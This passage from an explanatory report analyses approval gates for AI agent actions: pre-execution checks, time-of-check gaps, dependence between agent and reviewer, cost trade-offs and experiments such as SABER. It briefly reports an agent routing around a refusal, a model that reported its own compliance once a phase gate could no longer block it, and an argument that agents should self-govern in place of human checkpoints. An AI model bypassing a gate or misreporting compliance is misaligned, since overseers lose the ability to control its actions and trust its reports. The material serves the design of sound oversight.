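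1. Intercept the call. The agent's software passes the deletion request to the gate, and the database server receives nothing yet.

2. Fix the exact arguments. The gate stores its own copy of the call and replaces anything whose meaning could shift. "The latest backup" becomes one particular backup. If the call runs a script, the gate also stores a digest, a short code computed from the script's contents that changes if anyone edits them.

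3. Classify the call. Rules on the tool, target and arguments determine whether it needs a hold. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises against leaving this to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request, because hostile text could lead it to rate a dangerous call as low-risk.

4. Hold the call. The gate records it as pending and informs the agent. In Zhang's design the agent may continue with other actions that don't need a hold.

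5. Gather separate evidence. The gate looks up `db-7f3a` in the company's inventory. Wang and colleagues insist that an agent's plan, a tool's success code or a matching name does not establish a fact about the object.

6. Decide. The gate, or a person using it, compares the evidence with the rules and with what the user asked for.

7. Bind the release to those arguments. The release covers the deletion of `db-7f3a` in its current state and nothing else.

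8. Execute once. The gate sends its stored copy of the call and marks the release as used. It attaches a unique key so that the server can recognise an accidental repeat.

9. Confirm the effect. The gate reads the system back to see what changed. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent told to widen the channels in a battery cooling plate. The design program reports that it saved the file, but the channels are still 1.5 mm wide.

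The last step can't undo a mistaken deletion, but it can still keep the agent from basing later work on something that didn't happen.

### Missing facts and confirmed violations

A gate that can only allow or deny has to treat "this is the production database" and "the inventory has no entry for this database" alike. Wang and colleagues keep them apart. Let $V$ be the set of rules that reliable evidence shows the action would break, and $U$ the set of required facts that are still unknown. Leaving out some refinements, their decision rule is

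$$
\text{decision} =
\begin{cases}
\text{REJECT} & \text{if } V \neq \varnothing \\
\text{HOLD} & \text{if } V = \varnothing \text{ and } U \neq \varnothing \\
\text{release} & \text{if } V = U = \varnothing \text{ and the other conditions are met.}
\end{cases}
$$

If the inventory lists `db-7f3a` as production, $V$ contains a violation and the gate rejects the call. Evidence about something else, such as proof that the user has authority to delete test databases, can't turn the rejection into a release. If the inventory has no entry for `db-7f3a`, $V$ is empty but $U$ is not, so the gate returns HOLD. Once the database team adds the entry, the call can go forward without the agent proposing it again.

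Whether the agent receives a HOLD or a bare refusal affects what it does next. After a bare refusal, it may look for another way to reach the same result, as the agent in Anthropic's deployment incident did. A HOLD can specify the missing fact and who can supply it. If the deletion was correct, it is still a false hold, because someone had to wait, but it is easier to resolve than a rejection. The rule depends on someone listing the right facts to require, because an unknown fact that nobody listed never enters $U$. Wang and colleagues found cases in their own prototypes where the list omitted a mandatory check.

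*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses beyond allow and deny: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. For example, a gate could narrow an agent's permissions, or modify a deletion so that it takes effect after 48 hours. If the gate modifies a call, the approval has to apply to the modified version. Rolling back is possible only for reversible effects.

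### When a release stops being valid

Suppose a reviewer confirms that `db-7f3a` is an unused test database and approves its deletion. The software then has the model generate the call again, and the model writes `db-7f8a`. A release for "the database deletion" would cover the new call, although nobody has checked its target. An unchecked action can also go through when the call looks the same, if the call runs a script that the agent edits after approval.

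Conditions can also change while the arguments stay the same. The database may be unused when the reviewer checks it at 10:00 but have a live application connected by 10:20. When the approved call runs at 10:30, it is identical to the one the reviewer saw, but the reason for approving it no longer holds. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

Both problems suggest a strict test immediately before execution. Let $d$ be the digest of the approved call and everything it runs, $v$ the version of the target that the reviewer checked, and $t_{\text{exp}}$ the time when the release expires. The gate should execute a call $a'$ at time $t$ only if

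$$
\text{digest}(a') = d \;\wedge\; \text{version}(t) = v \;\wedge\; t < t_{\text{exp}} \;\wedge\; \text{the release is unused.}
$$

If any part of the check fails, the action goes back for a new decision. The version number has to change whenever anything the reviewer relied on changes. If it changed only when someone edited the database's tables, it would stay the same when a new application was connected.

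Wang and colleagues also specify the order of the gate's checks. The gate first compares the target's current version with the expected one, and a mismatch voids the approval even if the release hasn't expired. It then checks that the release covers this action, object and range of parameters, and finally looks for duplicate requests. The duplicate check comes last because recognising a repeated request doesn't establish that the action is still permissible.

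Zhang's PunkGo, by contrast, resubmits the original action from the beginning when a person approves it. It checks again that the agent is active and still has the relevant permissions, and skips only the hold and the second charge to the agent's budget. This would catch a permission that someone withdrew during the wait. The description doesn't include a new check of the target, so an approval for `db-7f3a` would still stand if a live application had started using it during the wait, as long as the agent's permissions stayed the same.

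Even a check one millisecond before execution leaves a small gap in which the object can change. Closing that gap requires support from the system that receives the call. Some web services accept conditional requests, which make a change only if the object is still at a given version, such as version 12. If it isn't, the server refuses the request. Where a system lacks this feature, Wang and colleagues propose that the connecting software use locks or staging, and report the outcome as unresolved if it can't confirm what happened.

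### What to do when time runs out

"Timeout" covers two situations that need different responses. One is when no reviewer answers. PunkGo treats silence as a rejection. AWS suggests trying a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. Work at an industrial hold point also stays stopped if no one responds.

Blocking an action can cause harm. For example, an agent moving a website to a new server may have shut down the old one before it reaches the hold, leaving customers unable to use the site during the wait. It makes sense to put the hold before the first step of such a sequence, when stopping would do little harm.

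In the other situation, the gate has sent the call but no reply comes back. The server may have done nothing, or it may have made the payment and lost the connection before confirming it. Sending the call again could therefore pay twice, so Wang and colleagues require the software to look up the existing job first. They add that if a release expires during a long simulation, the software shouldn't automatically stop the job, because that could destroy results that nobody can recover. The job is allowed to finish, but the system keeps its output separate until someone has checked it against current versions and rules.

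If a gate loses contact with its own inventory or rule service, Wang and colleagues block high-risk write actions. They allow low-risk reads to continue with logging alone, but the results can't serve as formal evidence.

### Where the designs put the decision

The algorithm places the decision at a single tool call, but designers can also place it earlier or later. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing safeguards by the point at which they allow or block an effect. As the wrong-database example shows, early checks can prevent harm but have little to examine, while later checks can cover more of what the agent did but may come too late.

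| When the decision comes | What the check can see | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent plans | The prompt and other text | A legitimate request to delete a test database |
| At the tool call | One call and its arguments | A deletion of `db-7f3a`, whatever that is |
| During execution, in a sandbox | Files, processes and network traffic | A permitted connection to the database server |
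| Before output leaves the system | The outgoing message or data | A command that contains no secrets |
| After the effect | The changed system and its logs | Missing customer records |

Chen and colleagues put the limit formally. Let $\pi_M(H)$ be the part of the agent's history $H$ that a safeguard $M$ can observe. If a harmful history $H$ and a harmless history $H'$ satisfy

$$
\pi_M(H) = \pi_M(H'),
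$$

then $M$ can't reliably decide which one to stop. A gate that sees only the call has this problem with `db-7f3a`, and access to an inventory solves it by enlarging what the gate observes.

An inventory doesn't help when the harm comes from a combination of steps. In the Cordon paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and sends the summary to a chat channel. Each call looks reasonable on its own. Cordon therefore treats the whole task as one transaction, an idea from databases. In the prepare stage, the agent changes a shadow copy of its files, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon then validates the task as a whole, including which results each message drew on. If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes real and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

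A reviewer of a whole task has much more information than a reviewer of a single call. Chen and colleagues report that Cordon intercepted all 45 risky workflows in their test. But staging suits some tasks better than others. An agent can draft a chat message and continue working, but if its next step needs a booking reference, it has to make the booking first, so tasks like that still need a decision partway through.

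IACDM places its gates further apart, between phases of a software project such as architecture and coding. A program outside the model tracks the phase. The model can request to move on, but the program blocks it until the phase has met its criteria. One gate requires that the design has nearly stopped changing between versions and has no unresolved critical findings. In one implementation, the program could no longer block the model, and the model began to report its own compliance. Moreira withdrew that version and describes the episode as a single uncontrolled observation. It is weak evidence, but it shows the failure that *Human Authority* warns about. Moreira also says the method's effectiveness is unproven, since nobody ran a comparison project without it. Phase gates can catch a bad design before anyone builds on it, but they don't stop a coding agent from deleting the wrong database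 during the coding phase.

PunkGo applies holds to single actions. A person writes rules that each specify a pattern of targets and a type of action (observe, create, mutate or execute). For example, a rule could hold every change to files in a finance folder but let the agent read them freely. Each agent has a budget, and a rejected or expired hold deducts 20% of what the action would have used. The deduction is meant to discourage agents from probing their limits with endless requests, but it also applies to legitimate requests that expire because the reviewer is away.

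A more serious limitation, which Zhang acknowledges, is that PunkGo records and approves actions but doesn't carry them out or contain them. For an "execute" action, the agent runs the command itself and then submits the result. An agent with direct access to the database server could delete `db-7f3a` and report it afterwards, so PunkGo would hold up the log entry rather than the deletion. To make PunkGo a true hold point, a developer would have to add a sandbox that lets the agent reach the server only through the gate.

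### Approval features in current products

AWS documents several ways to build a hold. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, a developer can turn on user confirmation for a particular function. The agent then pauses before running the function, and the developer's application shows the user its name and parameter values with a yes-or-no choice. A second feature, return of control, applies to a whole group of actions. It hands each call to the application, which can check it against other records, change it or reject it.

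These features suit cases where the person using the agent is also the approver. For a separate reviewer, AWS recommends Step Functions, its service for running workflows. The workflow issues a token and pauses. An approval application shows the case to the reviewer and returns the token with a success or failure message. The application holds the credentials needed to return the token, so if the developer keeps them away from the agent, the result is the structural gate that *Human Authority* describes. The developer still has to make sure the action runs with the arguments the reviewer saw.

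AWS's baseline lets read-only actions run freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk writes, and sets stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS warns that sending everything to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals. To reduce the load, a reviewer can approve a pattern of operations once, and later operations that match it run without another review. AWS wants these approvals limited to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and rules out blanket approval for a whole type of operation. Even under a narrow approval, the reviewer doesn't check each exact call. A standing approval to delete any database whose name begins with "test" would also allow the deletion of an important database that someone had named that way. Claude Code's "ask" rules avoid this problem by stopping for approval each time, but they cause more interruptions.

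AWS and Anthropic differ on what a reviewer should see. AWS considers it a mistake to show only the proposed action, and says the reviewer should also see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary from its automatic reviewer. AWS is writing about human reviewers, who may not understand a command without an explanation. But in the experiment by Masuda and colleagues, a second search worked better when the marks from the first were hidden, which is a reason for caution about showing the agent's reasoning to people as well. An approval screen could show the gate's own evidence first and the agent's explanation only on request.

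A feature may not work as its documentation describes. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that pauses in six agent frameworks didn't reliably prevent the paused action from taking effect.

### What developers do in practice

For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. Each picked one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls they used. Seven described workflows in which a person confirms, approves or revises the agent's actions. One such agent asks before it runs a function that deletes a policy. Another developer added human checks partway through long tasks so that users didn't have to wait an hour to find out the agent had gone the wrong way.

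Fourteen developers used "action validation", often by having a second model judge the first one's output, reasoning or tool use. Much of this checking happens after a tool has run, so it overlaps only partly with a hold point. Nine restricted which data or tools the agent could access.

These counts don't show how common approval gates are. All the developers worked for one company, and someone who discussed a data leak might not have mentioned an approval step elsewhere in the same product. The researchers also recruited people with experience reducing risks, who probably use more controls than most developers.

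Seventeen developers worried that their controls were themselves inconsistent, often because the controls also ran on language models. One said that adding a model as a checker meant "introducing another point of failure". Another had a validator agent that couldn't always tell whether an explanation was relevant to the steps it was meant to justify. Some teams had written access or safety rules into the agent's instructions and feared the agent would break them.

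Practical drawbacks also limited what teams built. Twenty-two developers said controls added engineering work, some of which continued after launch as new attacks appeared. Twelve described a trade-off with performance, because an agent with fewer tools and more checks could do less for its users.

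## What a gate can catch in principle, and what it costs

Whether a gate is worth the engineering work and lost speed depends on how many errors it catches and how many correct actions it stops. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 write actions, 200 of them (2%) are wrong, and the gate misses 5% of wrong actions. If the gate's failures are independent of the agents' failures, it catches 190 of the 200 and lets 10 through.

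### How dependence changes the count

Nuclear risk analysts met this problem when estimating how often two human errors would coincide. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give an example with two neighbouring valves. An operator has to reopen both after maintenance, and the system works if either one is open. The operator forgets a given valve once in 100 times. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both valves stay shut, but this assumes the errors are independent. If an operator who forgets one valve always forgets the other, both stay shut once in 100 times.

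Their method, known as THERP (technique for human error rate prediction), sorts dependence into five levels. Let $N$ be the checker's own miss rate, the probability of missing an error when nothing links the checker to the person who made it. The formulas give the probability that the checker misses an error the first person has made. The last two columns apply them to the 200 wrong actions with $N = 0.05$.

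| Dependence | Probability of a miss | With $N = 0.05$ | Errors released out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 5% | 10 |
| Low | $(1+19N)/20$ | 9.75% | about 20 |
| Moderate | $(1+6N)/7$ | 18.6% | about 37 |
| High | $(1+N)/2$ | 52.5% | 105 |
| Complete | $1$ | 100% | 200 |

The formula for high dependence amounts to assuming that the checker is certain to fail in half the cases and has its ordinary miss rate in the other half. Under moderate dependence it is certain to fail in one in seven cases, and under low dependence in one in 20. A better checker therefore doesn't help much if it is still highly dependent. Halving $N$ from 5% to 2.5% would reduce the errors released from 105 to about 103, while keeping $N$ at 5% and reducing dependence from high to moderate would reduce them to 37. A company that upgrades its reviewing model but still has it read the agent's own notes may be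 making the less useful change.

Swain and Guttmann consider zero dependence "most unusual" when one person checks another's work, and think complete dependence is also unlikely. They give no fixed rules for choosing among the three levels in between. They acknowledge that much of the handbook rests on their own judgement, and write, "we hope that others will verify our speculations". Their chapter on dependence is mainly about one person doing several tasks, and they are most confident in the method for routine operations.

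These formulas apply to language models only by analogy. The fractions don't come from model failures, and two copies of one model could easily be more dependent than two plant workers. The 105 therefore illustrates how much dependence can matter, but it is not a forecast for a particular gate.

The handbook recommends measuring the probabilities directly wherever data exist, which is easier with software than with people. A developer can collect an agent's wrong actions, run the gate on them, and count how many it releases. Running the same gate on similar errors from an unrelated source gives an estimate of $N$, and the difference between the two miss rates measures dependence. Dependence will probably vary with the type of error. A gate that uses the company's inventory may be nearly independent when the agent miscopies `db-7f3a`, and completely dependent when the agent's outdated note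 came from that inventory.

### Correct actions that the gate stops

The other 9,800 actions are correct. If the gate wrongly stops 5% of them, it makes 490 false holds while catching 190 errors, so 28% of the stopped actions are wrong. With high dependence, the gate catches 95 errors for the same 490 false holds, and the share falls to 16%. Both 5% rates are assumptions, but most stopped actions will be correct for any gate whose false-hold rate is well above the agent's error rate.

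With a less accurate agent, more of the same gate's holds would be justified. If 20% of the actions were wrong, the gate would catch 1,900 errors with 400 false holds, so 83% of its holds would be justified. If only 0.2% were wrong, it would catch 19 errors with 499 false holds, and only 4% of its holds would be justified. A gate that was useful with one model can therefore become mostly a nuisance with a more accurate one, unless someone also reduces its false holds.

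In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) measured how often agents do something wrong. They gave 24 models 690 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and updating customer records, in a simulated workplace with five databases. A program compared the final state of the databases with the correct one. Claude Fable 5, the most successful of the models they tested in June 2026, caused a harmful side effect, such as an email to the wrong person, in 1.9% of tasks. The rate was 3.9% for GPT-5.5, 16.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 44.3% for Mistral Small 4.

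The 1.9% is close to the 2% in the example, but it counts tasks rather than write actions. One task may need several writes and another none, so we can't convert the figure to a rate per write without knowing how many writes the agents made. The 1.9% may also be too low for real offices. The tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so models may have seen them in training, and a real inbox is larger and messier than the simulated one.

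In Styles and Miller's results, Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks, which leaves about 16 failures, and about 13 of those had harmful side effects. For this model, the results suggest the opposite of their claim that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. Some of the side effects may have been as minor as an unwanted meeting. Still, when Fable 5 failed, it usually did so by taking an action, which a gate could in principle have stopped.

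The error rate also depends on the task. The leading models in this test no longer updated the wrong calendar event, but wrong targets were common in the test by Suresh Babu and Indukuri, which was full of near-duplicate records. A company with 40 databases with names like `db-7f3a` will probably see more wrong targets than the WorkBench figures suggest.

### Which errors one held action can reveal

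Some errors are visible in the action itself and others are not, but a single miss rate combines them. The table covers nine types of error and assumes a gate that holds one write action at a time.

| Type of error | Can the held action reveal it? | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Yes, if the gate can identify the target | An inventory that the agent can't edit |
| Wrong argument | Often | A record of the right value, or a limit |
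| Missing authority | Yes | Its own list of who may do what |
| Stale information | Yes, if the gate checks again | A fresh reading of the current state |
| Mistaken goal | Sometimes | The user's own words, correctly understood |
| Harm spread over harmless-looking steps | No | The history of the whole task |
| A needed action never taken | No, because there is no call to hold | A list of what should have happened |
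| Disclosure through a read | No, because the gate holds only writes | Holds on some reads and outgoing traffic |
| Evidence planted by an attacker | Only if the gate's evidence is clean | A source the attacker can't write to |

A wrong argument is easy to catch when the right value is on record. If an agent tries to refund $500 on a $50 order, the gate can compare the two amounts. If the user asked for "a reasonable goodwill payment", there is no right value to look up, and the gate can only enforce a limit. Missing authority is easier to catch, because the gate can check who made the request and what that person may do, but an authorized action can still be wrong.

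Whether a gate can catch stale information depends on when it reads its own data. A gate that reads an account's balance just before a payment can catch an agent that is relying on that morning's figure. If the gate uses a stored copy of the same figure, it will make the same error.

Mistaken goals are harder for a gate to catch. In one WorkBench task, the user asked the agent to check whether a colleague, Dmitri, had any overdue tasks and, if so, to book a half-hour meeting with him. Dmitri had none, but the model treated two tasks due that day as overdue and booked the meeting. The booking itself looks normal. To catch the error, a gate would have to identify the condition in the user's request and check it against the task board. A second language model might do that, but it might also treat tasks due that day as overdue.

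Some harm shows up only when the steps are added together. Suppose payments above $1,000 need a manager's approval, and an agent makes ten payments of $900 to the same supplier. A gate that keeps a running total would stop the second payment, while one that checks each call separately would release all ten. Cordon addresses this weakness by checking the whole task at once.

A gate on actions can't catch an agent's failure to act, because there is no action to check. In another WorkBench task, the agent had to compare the growth in engaged users with the growth in average session duration, then create a task and schedule a meeting if the first was larger. The model instead compared a percentage with a raw number, concluded that the condition was false, and did neither. A related problem is that many of the benchmark's search tools return at most five results, and models sometimes take those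 five for the full list. An agent told to cancel eight meetings might then cancel only five, and a gate would correctly release each cancellation. A developer could catch both errors by also holding the agent's final message until a program has compared the results with the request.

Reads can also do harm. Opening a web page is a read, but if the page's address contains a customer's password, the site's owner receives the password. A gate that lets every read through would not stop this. Holding every read would be very slow, so it makes more sense to check only those that send data outside the company.

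Planted evidence can remove a gate's independence if it reaches the gate's sources as well as the agent's. An attacker might write in a support ticket that `db-7f3a` is an old test copy. If only the agent reads the ticket, a gate with its own inventory still stops the deletion. If the company updates the inventory automatically from support tickets, the agent and the gate will both rely on the false claim. Running the gate on a separate machine would not help, because it would still use the same inventory.

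These blind spots set a minimum for the gate's miss rate. If the gate has no relevant evidence for 60 of the 200 wrong actions, it releases all 60. If it also misses 5% of the other 140, it releases 7 more, so 67 errors get through rather than 10. This total excludes harmful reads and actions the agent wrongly failed to take, because the original count covers only the 10,000 write actions.

### When a hold point pays for itself

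Let $p$ be the probability that an action is wrong, $d$ the probability that the gate stops a wrong action, and $L$ the loss a wrong action would cause. Without a gate, the expected loss is $pL$. A gate reduces this by $pdL$.

The gate has two costs. Each review costs $c$, whether or not it finds anything. In addition, the action is correct with probability $1-p$, and the gate then stops it with probability $f$, which costs $D$ in delay. The hold is worthwhile when

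$$
p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,D.
$$

The table shows this calculation for an automatic check on a file edit and an administrator's check on a database deletion, using invented amounts.

| | File edit | Database deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, $p$ | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate, $d$ | 95% | 95% |
| Loss from an error, $L$ | $5 | $200,000 |
| Cost of a review, $c$ | $0.01 | $10 |
| False-hold rate, $f$ | 5% | 5% |
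| Cost of a false hold, $D$ | $2 | $50 |
| Expected loss avoided | $0.095 | $3,800 |
| Expected cost of the hold | $0.108 | $12.45 |

The file is under version control, so a developer can undo a bad edit in a few minutes. Holding the edit costs slightly more than it saves, and would even if the check were free, because the false holds alone cost 9.8 cents per edit and the gate saves only 9.5 cents. To make this hold worthwhile, the developer would have to reduce the false holds or limit the check to riskier files.

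For the deletion, the result isn't close. The hold would pay even if only about one deletion in 15,000 were wrong. It would also pay with a highly dependent reviewer, whose detection rate of 47.5% would still avoid an expected loss of $1,900. But that reviewer leaves an expected loss of $2,100 per deletion, compared with $200 for an independent one. The inequality compares a hold with no hold at all, so almost any gate on a disastrous action will pass. To choose between two gates, a company should compare the total expected cost of each, including the errors it releases:

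$$
c + (1-p)\,f\,D + p\,(1-d)\,L.
$$

Making an action reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay, can be a better investment than checking it. If a similar delay reduced the loss in the example from $200,000 to $500, the administrator's check would save $9.50 and cost $12.45, so the company could drop the check. The delay helps only if someone notices the error within the 48 hours.

Swain and Guttmann give an example of how much a later check can help when an error does its damage over time. A technician tests a backup diesel generator every Monday and has a 1% chance of forgetting to put it back in service. An inspector looks immediately afterwards and misses the error 10% of the time. With no further check until the next test, human error keeps the generator out of service 0.1% of the time on average. A second check four days after the test lowers this to about 0.06%. The second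 check misses only 5% of errors, but by then a generator left out of service has already been unavailable for four days. A later check would have no such benefit for a deletion that takes effect immediately.

The inequality uses averages, which aren't enough when a single loss could bankrupt the company. $p$ and $L$ are also hard to estimate for rare events, but the decision often doesn't require precise numbers. For the deletion, the two sides differ by a factor of about 300, so the estimates could be badly wrong without changing the answer. For actions nearer the break-even point, the false-hold rate is worth measuring.

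A company can also vary $p$ within one type of action. A deletion is more likely to be wrong if the user never named the database, or if several databases have similar names. A gate can treat these conditions as error precursors and require a person's approval only when they are present. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes this kind of graduated human oversight for coding agents in regulated industries.

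### Where to use limited human attention

The inequality treats each hold separately, but one person may have to review them all. Suppose the administrator checks ten deletions a day and catches 95% of the wrong ones. The company then adds several hundred file edits to the same queue, and the administrator has to hurry and catches only 70% of the wrong deletions. If 2% of deletions are wrong and each one missed loses $200,000, this adds $10,000 a day in expected losses. A calculation of whether to check file edits would leave out this loss if it counted only the minutes each review takes.

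In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) analyse how to schedule a fixed number of reviews. They consider long pieces of work, such as a report, that an agent produces one part at a time while a person sometimes reads the draft and asks for changes. The agent doesn't fully know what the person wants. In their model, the expected error in each new part grows with the number of parts produced since the last review. A review reduces the error in the parts it covers to a fixed fraction of what it was. Later reviews take more effort because there is more to read.

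Let $g_0$ be the number of stages up to the first review, $g_1$ the number between the first and second, and so on. With $K$ reviews, the best schedule satisfies

$$
g_0 \le g_1 \le \cdots \le g_{K-1}.
$$

The gaps between reviews should grow or stay the same as the work proceeds. If reading takes almost no effort, the best gaps are nearly equal. If the effort rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very start. With ten stages, three reviews, reviews that remove 80% of the error, and moderate reading effort, the best times for review in the model are after stages 1, 4 and 9.

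Luo and Ding tested several schedules with language models playing the agent, the human reviewer and the judge. In the first test, the agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 scientific papers. Without reviews, the average score was 3.93 out of 10. Every schedule with three reviews scored between 4.86 and 5.06, differences too small to rank the schedules with confidence. The late schedule did as well as the early ones but required far more reading.

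Timing seemed to matter more in the second test, which involved building ten web pages. The score was 4.36 without reviews, 7.74 with reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6, and 6.58 with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9. Early correction apparently helped, but the evidence for widening the gaps between reviews was weaker, since an almost evenly spaced schedule scored 7.56 and reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9 scored 7.04. The simulated reviewer also had access to the real related-work section or the design brief and never got tired, so these results may overstate how much a busy person would help.

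This kind of schedule helps check whether an agent is heading in the right direction, but like the phase gates in IACDM, it won't stop a deletion that happens between two reviews. An irreversible action still needs its own hold.

Luo and Ding assume that a review improves the work. Ramirez and Plajutin (2026) argue in *The Intervention Penalty* that frequent human checkpoints can make a coding agent perform worse, much as micromanagement can with human workers. They model this penalty mathematically and in a simulation. In their results, how often humans intervene may predict a decline in performance better than the remaining differences in the agents' capability do. They conclude that, in software development where AI is already capable enough, "structured self-governance" is preferable to human oversight of each action.

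A simulation like this can show what would follow if interruptions harmed an agent's work, for example that a small penalty could become serious over hundreds of checkpoints. It can't show that real agents suffer the penalty, because the researchers built it into the model. In tests by Luo and Ding, every schedule with reviews scored higher than no review, which is evidence against such a penalty. But the tests used only three reviews per task, so they don't rule out harm from approving every action.

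The comparison with micromanagement is also doubtful for the common kind of hold in which the gate releases the call unchanged. A worker whose manager keeps interrupting may lose concentration or motivation, but a language model is idle during a hold and may afterwards receive exactly the text it would have received without one. Its next step should be no worse unless something else changed during the wait. Rejections and corrections, however, add text to the agent's context and may send it in a wrong direction. An experiment could separate these effects by giving agents the same tasks with different numbers of holds, first with a reviewer who releases every correct call unchanged and then with one who also comments.

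If a real penalty exists, a developer can add it to the cost of each review, $c$. Even a few cents would strengthen the case against holding routine file edits, which is close to what Ramirez and Plajutin recommend. For the database deletion, each interruption would have to cause almost $3,800 of damage to justify removing the hold.

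## Experiments in which the agent checks its own action

A self-check is the easiest safeguard for a developer to add to an agent, because it requires only an instruction to reread the call before sending it, with no reviewer or inventory. It is the software counterpart of STAR, and in theory it is just as poor at catching errors that come from wrong beliefs.

In 2023 several teams had language models critique and revise their own output, and results improved on many tasks. Huang and colleagues then found in 2024 that without outside feedback, self-correction doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites that finding as evidence that feedback should come from a source the model can't reach. But an agent, unlike a model that only reasons, can run a test or look up a record before it acts, and more recent experiments have measured how much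 that helps.

### Which errors turn success into failure

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) first examines which of an agent's errors matter. It uses τ-Bench, which simulates customer service at an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records, and changes them according to company policy.

They compare a successful run $\tau^\star$ with another attempt $\tau'$ at the same task and find the first step $t$ at which the actions differ. With $Z = 1$ for a failed run and $Z = 0$ for a successful one, the difference is a "decisive deviation" when

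$$
\Delta_t^+(\tau', \tau^\star) = 1 \quad \text{if } Z(\tau^\star) = 0 \text{ and } Z(\tau') = 1.
$$

This definition can blame the wrong step. If an agent makes a harmless extra search at step 3 and cancels the wrong flight at step 9, the deviation is at step 3. The statistical test doesn't locate the first deviation at all. It counts the write actions $M$ and read actions $N$ in each run, and measures how far the counts are from those of the successful run:

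$$
d_{\text{mut}} = |M(\tau') - M(\tau^\star)|, \qquad d_{\text{non}} = |N(\tau') - N(\tau^\star)|.
$$

A logistic regression then estimates how much each extra mismatch changes the odds of success. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more each mismatch lowers the odds.

| Model | Domain | Odds ratio per write mismatch | Odds ratio per read mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
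| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, suppose the chance of success is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. One write mismatch would reduce it to about 14%, while one read mismatch would reduce it only to about 76%. (The paper's abstract swaps the airline and retail figures.)

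Part of this result follows from how τ-Bench scores tasks. The score depends heavily on the final state of the database, which a read can't change, so an agent that makes the wrong number of writes will nearly always fail. A misread fare can still cause a wrong booking, but the regression attributes that failure to the write. The counts also don't capture the error in the wrong-database example. The user wanted one deletion and the agent made one, so $d_{\text{mut}}$ is zero even though the customer records are gone.

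The result still supports checking writes rather than every step. Most errors that start in a read change nothing until the agent makes a write, and writes made up only 14 to 18% of the agents' steps.

### What SABER adds before a write

SABER gives the main model a helper, which can be a second model or another copy of the same one. The helper does three things:

- When the main model proposes a write, the helper restates it in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. Cuadron and colleagues call this mutation-gated verification.
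- Just before a write, it inserts a short reminder of the relevant rules into the main model's reasoning. This is targeted reflection.
- It divides the conversation into blocks, summarises them, and passes on only those most relevant to the latest request. This is context cleaning.

In the paper's example, a customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline doesn't allow. An agent without safeguards changes it anyway, at an extra cost of $100. With reflection alone, the agent reads that such tickets can't be changed, but then cancels the booking, which the customer didn't want. When verification is added, the customer learns that the agent is about to cancel and tells it to leave the booking as it is.

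Only the reflection step resembles STAR. The confirmation is a hold released by the user, who has information the agent lacks. This hold is fairly loose, because the action the main model writes after the user replies runs without another check. If the user rejects a cancellation and the model then writes a different wrong call, that call still runs.

The team also found many faults in τ-Bench. For example, a task might tell the customer to pay with "the credit card" when two cards were on file and the benchmark accepted only one. They judged 31 of 50 airline instructions and 53 of 115 retail instructions too vague, and released a corrected version. The table shows success rates without and with SABER, averaged over three runs.

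| Test | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3% → 63.3% | 45.3% → 62.6% | 51.3% → 56.0% |
| Retail, original | 64.3% → 71.6% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 73.3% → 78.3% |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5% → 78.2% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
| Retail, corrected | 66.9% → 77.7% | 81.4% → 83.0% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

Ten of the twelve scores rose and two fell slightly. Qwen3-Thinking gained the most overall. Changes of one to three points are too small to mean much, especially with only 50 airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues also tried Qwen3-Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, where they could use only the reflection step. Its score rose from 42.6% to 45.1%.

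Qwen3-Thinking gained 19.7 points on the corrected airline tasks with a different model, Qwen3-Instruct, as its helper, but only about 10 points when it was its own helper. The gain may have been smaller because a model that helps itself has the same blind spots in both roles (dependence again), or because Qwen3-Instruct writes better reminders. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each acted as their own helpers. Claude Sonnet 4 also played the customer in every τ-Bench run, so in the runs where it was the agent, the same model proposed the action, wrote the reminder and gave the confirmation.

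### Is it the pause or the reminder?

Cuadron and colleagues tested reflection and confirmation separately and together, using Qwen3-Thinking on the corrected tasks. On airline tasks, the model scored 58.0% with neither, 68.0% with reflection alone, 68.7% with confirmation alone, and 78.7% with both. On retail tasks, the corresponding scores were 66.9%, 80.8%, 80.5%, and 77.7%, so using both was slightly worse than using either alone.

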